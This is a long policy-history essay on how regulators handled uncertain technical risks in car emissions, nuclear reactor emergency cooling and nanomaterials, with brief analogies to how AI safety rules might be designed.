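Los Angeles County created an air pollution control district in 1947 to deal with smoke and industrial fumes. Officials did not suspect petrol vapour, which seemed harmless. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit then showed that hydrocarbons in the vapour react in sunlight with ozone and other gases to form substances that sting the eyes and damage crops. A 1953 report to the state legislature estimated that vehicles had emitted about 850 tons of hydrocarbons a day in 1948, second only to oil refineries and storage tanks. The report appears in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), a set of official papers that the carmakers' lawyers chose for the Supreme Court.

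Under pressure from California, the Automobile Manufacturers Association set up a joint research committee in 1953, and the industry spent about $1 million a year on the work. In July 1955 the companies signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' pollution-control patents royalty-free.

Some research from these years supports the argument for studying a problem before regulating it. Engineers had believed that a car produced more than half of its smog-forming exhaust while slowing down, which a simple fuel shut-off would have cured. The county's researchers, using better instruments, found that the share was under a quarter. Fitting the shut-off to three million cars would have taken two or three years, and growing traffic would have cancelled out the benefit. State legislators concluded in 1959 that fitting the devices would have been "a major blunder".

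By then engineers favoured two kinds of device for the exhaust system. A catalytic converter contains a material that makes unburned fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen, while an afterburner burns them in a small furnace. General Motors and Ford were both working on converters in 1959, but most new American cars didn't have one until the 1975 model year.

### The antitrust case

On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their association. Fifteen states repeated its allegations the next year, in wording the carmakers' lawyers called substantially the same. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleges that the companies agreed to install pollution controls only on dates they all accepted, to value outsiders' patents jointly, and to limit publicity about their research.

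An agreement like this could slow progress even if no one sabotaged research. A company that invented a better device had to share it free, so it gained no lead over its rivals, who would get the device even if they invented nothing themselves.

The complaint's clearest example is a connection that feeds gases from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back into the engine to burn. It cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. Carmakers fitted it to 1961 models in California and to 1963 models elsewhere. The government alleged that they could have fitted it nationwide a year earlier but agreed not to. The government also accused executives of lying when they told officials that exhaust controls on all 1966 models were technologically impossible.

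The carmakers denied wrongdoing. In General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), their lawyers argued that buyers would not pay for a device that raised a car's price and affected its performance, so the usual incentive to compete was missing. They added that companies had to cooperate to work out how to measure exhaust. The first point is a fair defence of pooling research, but also a good argument for regulation. If no buyer wants a cleaner car, there is no market for the research until a law creates one. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, drew that conclusion in 1970.

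The case ended on 29 October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge makes binding. There was no trial, and the companies admitted nothing. The judge called the government's theory "novel and unadjudicated". The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) includes the full text of the decree. The decree barred the companies from agreeing to delay devices or exchanging confidential research on them. It also barred them from jointly telling a regulator that they could not meet a standard or a date, unless the agency had authorised a joint statement. They had to license their pooled patents free to anyone who asked. They could still share basic research and measurement methods, the kinds of work most likely to help a regulator.

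No court decided whether the pool had caused a delay. In the private lawsuits, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The only delay given a length in the complaint, on the crankcase device, lasted one model year. Events in California are stronger evidence of a delay, because outsiders got a device approved there before any of the carmakers did.

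### California's two-device trigger

Under a law California passed in 1960, the state health department set limits on car emissions, and a new Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board tested devices against them. The board's *Report to Governor Edmund G. Brown and the Legislature* (1961) explains that once the board had certified two devices, controls would become compulsory on new cars within a year. Legislators did not have to vote again. They presumably required two devices so that no single patent holder could dictate the price.

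This design had an obvious weakness. If only carmakers could build a working device, they could put off the requirement indefinitely by failing to build one. But the prospect of a compulsory market attracted other companies, and in 1961 four partnerships applied for approval:

- Arvin Industries and Universal Oil Products, with a catalytic converter;
- American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy, with an afterburner they called the "Smog Burner";
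- W. R. Grace and Norris Thermador, with a catalytic converter;
- Walker Manufacturing and American Cyanamid, with a catalytic converter.

The board approved all four on 17 June 1964, after finding that they met the state's limits of 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide. The approvals made exhaust controls compulsory for 1966 models. On 12 August, the four big carmakers told the board that most of their 1966 cars would comply. Ford, General Motors and American Motors applied for approval of their own systems between 1 September and 28 October.

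Chrysler, at least, acted before it had a certified rival. It applied in July 1963, almost a year before the board certified anyone. Its "Cleaner Air Package" consisted mainly of changes to the fuel mixture and spark timing, while the other three carmakers' systems pumped air into the exhaust ports to burn leftover fuel. None of the four systems needed a catalyst. The speed with which the other three acted suggests that they had been waiting for a reason to act more than for a discovery.

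The outside companies gained little from their success. The carmakers used their own systems, and in September 1965 the board decided that certificates for new-car devices not yet in production would count only if the state introduced compulsory servicing. The market for used cars was no better. State law capped the price of a device at $65 including installation, and one approved device cost about $85 to $90. Another might have met the cap, but a Los Angeles official told legislators that its maker wanted some assurance about the legislature's plans before investing millions of dollars. After this, inventors might well have ignored the next trigger.

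A similar AI law could require developers to use a safety tool once officials had certified two that worked. Outside researchers could then trigger the requirement by building such tools, but only if developers let them study the models. The device makers of 1961 did not need the carmakers' permission, because anyone could buy a car.

California's legislature also retreated quickly from one of its rules. From January 1965, owners of used cars in several counties had to install crankcase devices. The requirement caused "great concern and confusion", and within the year legislators had suspended the penalties and then narrowed the rule, mostly to cars that were changing hands. The earlier worked example relied heavily on the assumption that legislatures will repeal a rule that turns out badly, and this is one case that supports it.

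### Ninety percent by 1975

Congress authorised federal emissions limits for new cars in 1965, partly because carmakers would have had trouble meeting different limits in each state, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). The first limits applied to 1968 models. In 1967, after the federal government had adopted these binding limits, Congress overrode state limits but let California apply for permission to set stricter ones. Trump's 2025 order on state AI laws, by contrast, came with no federal limits to replace them.

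The Clean Air Act amendments of 31 December 1970 went much further. They required 1975 model-year cars to emit 90 percent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed, and 1976 models to emit 90 percent less nitrogen oxide than 1971 cars not subject to a nitrogen oxide limit. Economists call such a law technology-forcing, because it requires a result that existing technology cannot achieve. E. M. Cole, a General Motors executive, said in 1970 that his company "does not at this time know how" to reach the 1975 levels in production vehicles.

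EPA reported to Congress in July 1971 that nobody had identified the final system for the 1975 standards or the technology for the 1976 standards. Informal industry estimates put the cost for 1975 at $80 to $600 a car. But companies had significantly increased their research since the Act passed, and their laboratories were already reporting lower emissions. The agency was "moderately optimistic" about 1975.

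Nitrogen oxides were harder to reduce. Burning fuel more completely cuts hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but tends to produce more nitrogen oxides, because nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine at high temperatures. A very lean mixture of fuel and air could in theory reduce all three pollutants, but most engines of the time misfired or stalled on it.

### The deadlines move

The Act let EPA's head postpone the 1975 limits by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and the technology was still unavailable. This reversed the usual burden of proof, because a company had to show that it could not comply. In the acid rain dispute, uncertainty was a reason to have no rule. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of EPA, refused a postponement in May 1972, and the carmakers sued.

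On 10 February 1973 a federal appeals court sent EPA's refusal to postpone the rule back to the agency, without ordering the postponement itself. The National Academy of Sciences had reported that the technology was not yet available, while EPA had relied on its own method of predicting how test cars would perform in production. Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, wrote for the court that the agency had not shown its method to be reliable. The judges also reasoned that an unnecessary postponement would mean one more year of somewhat dirtier new cars, while a wrong refusal could stop a major company from selling cars at all.

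Ruckelshaus granted the delay in EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), dated 11 April, and set interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones for California. That July, EPA gave carmakers another year to meet the nitrogen oxide limit. Muskie told the Senate in *The 1970 Clean Air Act* (1973) that the industry was campaigning nationally to change the law. Congress postponed all three limits in 1974, during the oil crisis, and in March 1975 EPA put off two of them again because it feared that the new converters gave off sulphuric acid. President Ford favoured keeping the existing limits for five more years, according to a White House memo (June 1975). Congress settled on a new schedule in 1977.

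| Model year | Hydrocarbons (grams per mile) | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original targets, for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975, national | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975, California | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 1977 to 1979 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1994 to 1996, in stages | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The hydrocarbon target took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide target six years late, with extra time for some engines. Carmakers did not have to meet the original nitrogen oxide target until the 1990s, about 18 years after the first deadline.

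The targets were missed but still led to large cuts in emissions. They were set at a tenth of the starting levels, which were therefore about 4.1 grams of hydrocarbon and 34 grams of carbon monoxide. The interim national limits for 1975, the year Congress had first chosen for meeting the targets, required cuts of about 63 percent in hydrocarbon and 56 percent in carbon monoxide. California's limits required cuts of about 78 and 74 percent.

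Most carmakers met the 1975 limits with catalytic converters. Lead ruins the catalyst, so EPA also required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, which carmakers could not have arranged alone. For nitrogen oxides, engineers developed the three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once and became common on American cars around 1981. It works only if a sensor and a control system keep the air-fuel mixture almost exactly balanced. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that the costs of both generations of converter were significant but had only a minor effect on total car sales.

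### How much the rule achieved

Engineers had been testing catalytic converters for more than a decade before the 1970 Act, and General Motors presented results from one running on unleaded fuel in May 1969. For hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, the Act mainly made companies finish a known device, make it durable and put it on millions of cars. The three-way converter is a better example of invention under a legal requirement. No one can know what carmakers would have done in either case without the Act, but they had argued in court that the market gave them no reason to do this work.

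Breaking up the research pool had a drawback too. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the consent decree created an "information vacuum" just as EPA needed to know what was possible. The agency had to build its own knowledge through technical assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975.

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California relaxed the decree at the request of both sides. Its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) again allowed joint research on devices but still banned agreements to delay them. Joint research was probably less risky by then, because companies that must all meet a legal limit have a reason to share a solution and gain much less by agreeing to do nothing.

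As with acid rain, the strongest reason not to apply this history directly to AI is that a technician can measure the pollutant cheaply and exactly. Congress could therefore demand a 90 percent cut without knowing what device would deliver it. But developing the measurement methods took years, and the carmakers' pool did some of that work. The 1982 judgment lists 67 papers that the industry's exhaust measurement panel received between September 1967 and July 1969, on subjects such as how to measure nitric oxide and how humidity affects the results. This part of the joint research fits the precursor claim well. By July 1971, about six months after the Act passed, EPA had turned the percentages into numerical limits and published the tests for them.

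## Nuclear reactor cooling: research inside a licensing system

In 1970 nobody could measure what a full-size nuclear reactor would do if its main cooling pipe broke, because no such break had ever happened and nobody would cause one on purpose. American officials still had to decide whether new reactors would survive such an accident. In 1973 they set limits based on tests of short pieces of metal tube and deliberately pessimistic calculations. They relaxed the calculations in 1988, after researchers had spent more than $1.5 billion studying the accident. AI regulators have a similar problem, because some of the failures that worry them most have not happened either.

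The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and licensed nuclear power. It developed new reactors, paid for safety research at its national laboratories and decided which plants could open. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over licensing, a rush of orders strained the AEC. Power companies ordered 4 reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Manufacturers were designing plants of up to 1,000 megawatts when the largest in operation produced about 200. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent.

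### What emergency cooling does

A large reactor's core holds about a hundred tons of uranium inside tens of thousands of long, thin fuel rods. Each rod has a zirconium alloy wall called cladding. Water flows between the rods under high pressure, carrying away heat to make electricity and keeping the cladding at about 600°F. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops by itself, but radioactive material built up in the fuel keeps giving off enough heat to melt the core. The emergency core cooling system has to refill the core with water within a minute or so.

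Engineers had counted on the containment building, the shell around the reactor, to hold in radioactivity if emergency cooling failed. In 1967 an Atomic Energy Commission task force concluded that a molten core might break through that shell. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which researchers had barely tested.

### Failed tests and a quick rule

Since the early 1960s the AEC had planned to build a small reactor in Idaho, called the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), in which researchers could drain the cooling water on purpose. Weak management, a redesign and budget cuts delayed it. The AEC also diverted some of LOFT's money to its favourite project, breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use.

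In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers preparing for LOFT ran "semiscale" tests on an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real cooling systems would fail, but the computer programs engineers had used to design those systems had not predicted this result.

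The AEC responded within months with interim criteria, published on 29 June 1971 and effective at once, according to the court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). Plant owners had to show by calculation that emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a critical account written soon after these events, reports that every reactor in operation or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria. The NRC's history is less critical and notes that some owners would have to reduce peak power to comply, but it also says that the AEC acted hastily because officials wanted to avoid a public debate that would slow licensing.

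On 1 June, Morris Rosen, who headed the AEC branch that assessed how reactor systems perform, and his deputy Robert Colmar had told the officials drafting the criteria that the calculations were too uncertain to be "a clear basis for licensing".

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, publicised the failed tests in July 1971. Its main investigators were Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, and the physicist Henry Kendall. Neither knew much about reactors at first, but they had a legal way to challenge a plant, because it could not run without a licence and local groups could contest the application at a hearing.

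In December 1971 the board hearing the case of Indian Point 2, a reactor on the Hudson River above New York City, told the AEC it had serious questions about whether the interim criteria were technically sound or legally valid. If other boards had taken the same view, finished plants worth billions of dollars might have stood idle. The AEC had just opened a national proceeding to settle the matter for all plants. It promised to base its decision on the hearing record and to let its opponents cross-examine witnesses. After the opponents threatened a lawsuit, it also released most of the internal memos they wanted.

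The hearings lasted 135 days, and the transcript filled more than 22,000 pages. The most damaging testimony came from the AEC's own experts. Norman Lauben, who had helped write the interim criteria, testified that lowering one variable in the computer programs by 20 percent could mean that an approved cooling system would not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses put a change of that size within the uncertainty of measurement. Lauben's chairman disagreed with him, but admitted under questioning that Lauben understood the subject better than he did.

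Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had found that fuel rods swelled and burst hundreds of degrees below the peak temperature that the interim criteria allowed. Swollen rods might block the channels that emergency water had to flow through. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, said that many colleagues shared his doubts about the criteria, and read out 28 names when asked to prove it.

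General Electric was willing to accept the criteria as they stood, but every other reactor manufacturer asked the AEC to loosen them. Ford and Henry Kendall argued that nobody knew enough to license any water-cooled reactor. The AEC's regulatory staff proposed slightly stricter criteria, which the commissioners largely adopted on 28 December 1973.

The licensing system gave the critics limited power. In autumn 1972, while the national hearings on emergency cooling were still going on, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the issue and proceed with licensing 17 new plants. Henry Kendall concluded that the national hearings had served mainly to keep an awkward question out of the local ones. An appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to close or reduce power at 20 plants licensed under the interim criteria (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. NRC*, 1975).

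### Setting a limit without enough knowledge

The final criteria contain two numbers. The calculated temperature of the cladding may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C), and no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness may oxidise. Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, traced both numbers through the hearing record. (LOCA stands for loss-of-coolant accident.)

Very hot zirconium reacts with steam to form a brittle oxide, and oxygen also seeps into the metal underneath. If too much of the cladding has reacted, it may shatter when cold emergency water reaches it, and water may not be able to cool the broken core. Oak Ridge researchers heated pieces of cladding in steam, dropped them into water, cut them into rings and crushed the rings to see whether they would bend or snap. Up to 2,200°F, the result depended mainly on how much of the wall had reacted, and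 the AEC's staff derived the 17 percent limit from these and other tests. But six samples that spent two minutes at 2,400°F all snapped, even though most of the metal looked sound. The commissioners therefore added a temperature limit, because a limit on oxidation was not enough.

In some experiments, heated cladding had survived sudden cooling in water. The commissioners called these tests reassuring but chose not to rely on them, because they thought doing so "would involve an assumption of knowledge" about the accident that they did not have. In a real reactor, fuel rods might also pull against their supports, hit each other or shake in an earthquake. Nobody could calculate all these forces, so the commissioners required the cladding to keep some ability to bend. Japanese researchers later confirmed that cladding fixed at both ends breaks after less oxidation than cladding that is free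 to move.

The required calculation was also cautious. Companies had to calculate the peak temperature by following instructions called Appendix K. They had to assume the fuel produced more heat than was likely, and they could not count any cooling from water that briefly touched the rods again after the first loss. The 17 percent limit also depends on a particular equation for how fast zirconium oxidises. Hache and Chung point out that the limit would have been lower if the AEC had chosen a more accurate equation. A regulator who copied the number without the method would therefore have had a weaker rule.

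Because of these assumptions, the AEC only had to be confident that the cladding would get no hotter than the calculated temperature. Suppose a plant's calculation gives 2,300°F. The owner must reduce power until it gives 2,200°F. If the real temperature would have been 1,700°F, the public has lost some electricity for nothing. If it would have been 2,250°F, the rule has removed a real danger. The regulator can require the reduction without knowing which is true.

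Cautious assumptions can only cover errors that somebody has thought of. Few people in 1973 realised that hydrogen absorbed by the cladding also makes it brittle. Hache and Chung report that cladding with a lot of hydrogen can be too brittle to bend even when oxidation is below 17 percent. The commissioners had partly allowed for surprises by keeping a general requirement that the core stay in a shape that water can cool. According to *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory, the two numerical limits were stand-ins for that aim, and the general requirement was a safeguard against unforeseen kinds of failure.

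The hearings had also concentrated on a large pipe suddenly breaking. The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania began instead with a stuck valve, and the operators misread their instruments and turned down emergency cooling that was working. About half of the reactor's core melted, according to the NRC, though there was no major release of dangerous radiation.

### Unwelcome research and the end of the AEC

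The evidence that the AEC held back safety research is strong. Science magazine found that between 1965 and 1968 the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or 8.5 percent, of the money Congress had provided for reactor safety. In June 1971, the AEC cancelled funding for the fuel rod experiments at Oak Ridge soon after they began to produce troublesome results. The laboratory's director of nuclear safety research protested that "no one really knows" what would happen in a core that lost its coolant. For a time the AEC also withheld the semiscale results from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

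Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety work for the contractor at the Idaho test site, testified that AEC headquarters had made his laboratory remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. He thought officials wanted to avoid answering questions from the public. Milton Shaw, who ran both reactor development and safety research at the AEC, accepted the word "censoring" but said reports should be factual and not speculative. Like Rosen before him, Haire later lost his post, though officials denied punishing him for his testimony.

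Most of these details come from *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, which plainly favours the critics, but much of its evidence is testimony given under cross-examination. The NRC's history is more sympathetic to the AEC's engineers and still confirms the diverted money and the secrecy. AEC chairman James Schlesinger asked that Oak Ridge's witnesses give their views in full, and they did, so the AEC did not silence everyone.

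The reactor case is almost the reverse of the claim that research funding substitutes for binding regulation. Presidents Reagan and George W. Bush could offer research on acid rain and climate change because no finding would automatically force them to act. At the Atomic Energy Commission, a bad result could hold up a licence, so officials who wanted more reactors had a reason to want less research.

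In May 1973 a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw, who soon resigned. Congress went further and abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975 and got its own research programme, while reactor development went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The US government's AI testing office is still part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes industry, although the office does not issue licences.

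### Research that loosened the rule

LOFT, a working nuclear reactor about a fifth the size of the commercial type it imitated, did not produce results until after the rule was in place. Researchers completed 44 experiments there over nine years, ending in July 1985, and six simulated a large pipe break with a nuclear core, according to the NRC.

In *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide* (ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system), Minners (1985) reviewed a draft of NRC staff's findings. The cladding in LOFT had stayed more than 600°F cooler than Appendix K calculations predicted. Water rewetted the rods early in the accident, an effect the rule had required companies to ignore. Real fuel rods also cooled better than the electric heaters used in most other experiments. For the first part of the accident, the required estimate of heat from the fuel was more than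 20 percent too high.

The research also resolved two of the critics' main worries. The semiscale model had lost its emergency water because of its small size and the timing of the injection. Swollen fuel rods did not make cooling worse as the core refilled. The AEC had therefore been roughly right about the cooling systems, but in 1971 it did not have the evidence to know that.

The NRC had spent over $700 million on this research since the rule was written. The draft estimates that the Department of Energy and its predecessors, American industry and foreign researchers spent about the same amount, for a total of more than $1.5 billion. It also estimates that, without the unnecessary restrictions, plants could produce additional electricity worth several hundred million dollars a year. At $300 million a year, the research would have paid for itself in about five years.

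The revised rule, published on 16 September (Federal Register 1988), kept the limits of 2,200°F and 17 percent. Companies could keep using Appendix K, or they could calculate the accident realistically, estimate how wrong the calculation might be, and show a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC would accept a probability of 95 percent. For example, an owner might calculate that the cladding would most likely reach 1,500°F, with a 5 percent chance of exceeding 1,800°F. The owner would compare 1,800°F with the 2,200°F limit and could use some of the 400°F margin to run the plant at higher power. A 5 percent increase in power was worth $18 million to $127 million per plant over time.

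Nineteen commenters from the nuclear industry supported the change. One objector argued that large safety margins did no harm and that the NRC was acting only to save money. The NRC replied that such margins had "served the public well in 1974", when uncertainty was great, but that keeping them would now waste money that could improve safety elsewhere. It judged the added risk negligible, partly because a large pipe break is so unlikely. This answer is reasonable because the NRC had measured the margin before giving up part of it. A further amendment let reactor owners use a smaller margin for reactor power (Federal Register, 2000). The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still allowed both ways of calculating in 2026.

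### Who gained from knowing more

The cautious rule gave the companies a reason to do research. Before 1971 they could run their plants without proof that emergency cooling worked, so a new experiment could only hurt them. Afterwards, uncertainty about cooling reduced their output, and an experiment that showed a wider safety margin could let them recover some of it. Carmakers in California had the opposite incentive, because inventing a good emissions device would have hastened the requirement to install one.

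NRC staff disagreed about how strong the companies' incentive was. Bob Colmar, probably the Colmar who had criticised the interim criteria, argued in 1985 that the NRC should concentrate on safety and let industry propose changes that only saved money. Minners answered that the savings would go to electricity customers, who had no advocate except the government. Minners may have underestimated the companies' interest, since General Electric had already developed a more realistic calculation and won approval for it under an interim policy.

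A similar AI rule might restrict what a developer could do with a model until the developer had shown, on cautious assumptions, that the model would stay within some limit. Developers would then have a commercial reason to pay for interpretability research. But the AEC's engineers knew they had to keep the cladding cool and unbroken, and they could make cautious assumptions about temperature. The AEC could also refuse a licence, which no American, British or Canadian AI institute can do.

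Such a rule gives companies a reason to look for evidence that it is too strict, but not that it is too lax. By 1980, Argonne National Laboratory had published its findings on hydrogen, and its researchers had proposed replacing both the temperature and oxidation limits. The 1988 revision dealt with one way the rule was too lax, by barring new calculations from using a heat formula where it overstated cooling. The NRC did not consider changing the two limits, on which only three people had commented, all in favour.

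## Nanotechnology: safety research within a programme to promote an industry

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick). Gold can turn red or purple at this scale, and other materials become stronger or more reactive. In 2000 the US government started a programme to build an industry on these effects, and it spent some of the money studying whether they could also make a material dangerous. It was therefore promoting a technology while studying its risks, as it had with nuclear power. But many companies needed no licence to sell a nanomaterial, so evidence of danger would not automatically stop them.

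### A growth programme with a safety budget

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in his budget for fiscal year 2001. Its budget is the sum of what each agency spends on nanotechnology, with no central fund. That sum came to $464 million in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. In 2003 the House voted 405 to 19 to give the work a legal basis, and the Senate agreed unanimously.

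In the resulting *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Congress told the programme to secure American leadership, raise industrial competitiveness and speed up companies' use of the research. It also ordered research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Every three years, outside reviewers had to judge whether the programme was taking such concerns seriously enough. However, no finding by the researchers or reviewers would oblige an agency to regulate. Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies, with less than 1 percent for EPA, the only one of the five that regulates chemicals.

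The initiative's funding since 2001 totals nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). Safety research has always been a small part of this.

| Fiscal year | Total ($ million) | Safety research ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,424 | 48 | 3.4% |
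| 2010 | 1,913 | 90 | 4.7% |
| 2013 | 1,550 | 115 | 7.4% |
| 2015 (estimate) | 1,488 | 99 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | 2,248 | 54 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 | 49 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 1,449 | 16 | 1.1% |

The figures from 2024 onwards are for "responsible development", which may not match the older safety category exactly. For 2006, GAO counted $37.7 million of research aimed primarily at health and environmental risks, or 3 percent of the total. Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health safety impacts of nanotechnology* (2008) reports that Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, threatened to require 10 percent. The share then rose for several years but did not reach 10 percent. It jumped in 2013 partly because the Defense Department's nanotechnology spending fell by $256 million, which reduced the total.

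### New chemicals and old ones

EPA already had some power over nanomaterials under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. Anyone planning to make a new chemical must notify the agency first, and EPA can impose conditions before production begins. A company does not have to give this notice for a chemical already on EPA's list.

Much therefore depended on what counted as a new chemical. In January 2008 EPA confirmed its long-standing view that two materials with the same molecular identity are the same chemical, regardless of particle size. Carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, counted as new because their structure differs from that of graphite. A company that made a listed chemical in much smaller particles did not have to notify anyone, even if the small size was what made the product useful. Lawmakers writing an AI law would face a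 similar choice over whether a retrained model counts as a new product.

For new chemicals, EPA acted case by case. Between January 2005 and the end of 2008 it reviewed more than fifty notices for nanomaterials. It restricted how some companies could use their materials, limited releases into the environment, and required workers to wear gloves and respirators. It could also order tests where it thought the evidence was inadequate. EPA needed no new law for any of this, which is why these controls arrived within four years of the first of those notices. By August 2025 the number of notices had passed 160, according to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*.

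These orders are binding and give some support to the precursor claim. EPA consulted the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, about how to protect workers who handle new nanomaterials. NIOSH can only recommend safe practices, but EPA could write such advice into an order.

### The voluntary scheme

For other nanomaterials, EPA first asked companies to volunteer information. It held a public meeting about the idea in June 2005 and opened the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program on 28 January 2008. At the basic level, companies had six months to send in what they already knew about their materials' properties, hazards and uses, how people were exposed to the materials, and what precautions the companies took. At the in-depth level, EPA asked companies to sponsor new tests under a plan worked out with the agency. EPA staff approached more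 than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the program at over 30 meetings.

Sixteen companies and trade associations reported on 91 materials by the deadline for the programme's basic level, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). By 8 December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, many of them made only for research. Four companies had volunteered for the in-depth level, all with carbon nanotubes or a carbon nanoparticle.

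EPA compared the replies with two existing databases of nanomaterials and consumer products, and estimated that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The true share may have been smaller, because the databases were rough, and one included foreign suppliers and did not separate commercial products from research samples. A clearer problem was that very few companies sent studies of toxicity or of what happens to a material in the environment. EPA concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

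The low participation is unsurprising, because a company that volunteered had to pay for the tests and might learn something that would hurt sales, while a competitor that did nothing could carry on as before. Britain had opened a similar scheme in September 2006 and by late 2008 had received 11 submissions, two of them from academics. The British AI institute's voluntary access agreements have worked better, probably because it deals with a few prominent developers instead of hundreds of manufacturers.

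EPA nevertheless judged its scheme a success so far, because it had learned how companies protected their workers and had found several makers of nanotubes and similar materials that should have notified it under existing law. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) took the same results as proof that the voluntary approach had failed. Despite its own favourable view, EPA said it would consider requiring companies to report and test, a change that the Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Hibernation* attributes to the scheme's poor results.

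### Eight more years to a reporting rule

EPA proposed compulsory reporting in April 2015 and published the final rule on 12 January 2017, eight years after its report on the voluntary scheme. The rule was the first federal environmental regulation to require reports specifically on nanoscale materials, and it followed scrutiny by the White House budget office, according to Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017). The whole effort took ten years, according to Chemical Processing's *Report Your Nanoscale Materials* (2017). EPA then delayed the effective date from May to August 2017, and companies had a further year to report on materials they already made.

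EPA's rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), applies to listed chemicals that a company makes or processes in nanoscale form to gain some property that depends on size. The company must report once on each distinct form, telling EPA what the material is, how much the company makes and by what method, who may come into contact with it, and any health and safety information the company has or can reasonably obtain. For a new form, it must normally report at least 135 days before production. Companies with annual sales below $11 million are exempt.

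This is a light process rule. It does not require companies to run any tests, and EPA promised not to publish an inventory of nanomaterials based on the reports. The case-by-case orders go further, but only for new chemicals. Neither measure requires a company that makes a listed chemical in nanoscale form to test it, show that it is safe or keep within an exposure limit. EPA said in 2009 that it would also consider a testing rule, but its current summary of its nanomaterial controls does not include one.

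The reporting rule required companies to tell EPA what they knew. EPA expected it to cost industry about $28 million in the first year and $3 million a year after that. With the agency's own costs included, the estimated total over ten years came to about $6 million a year, roughly 6 percent of what the government spent on nanotechnology safety research in 2015.

Parts of the rule drew on publicly funded science. EPA took its explanation of "unique and novel properties" from the National Nanotechnology Initiative's definition of the field. To decide when two forms of a chemical are distinct, it used measurements such as surface area and the electrical charge near a particle's surface, and it referred companies to international technical guidance on some of these measurements. But EPA took the threshold for which products the rule covers from workplace safety rules, which already used 1 percent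 for most hazardous chemicals. It exempted materials in which nanoscale particles make up less than 1 percent of the weight. An earlier draft had set the threshold at 10 percent.

### Europe asks for tests

The European Union already placed more of the burden on companies. Its main chemicals regulation, REACH, requires manufacturers and importers to generate data on their substances and assess the risks. In 2012 the European Commission decided that REACH was the right framework for nanomaterials but needed more specific requirements. The Commission adopted these in December 2018, and they have applied since 1 January 2020. The EU was hardly quicker than the United States, but it required much more of companies.

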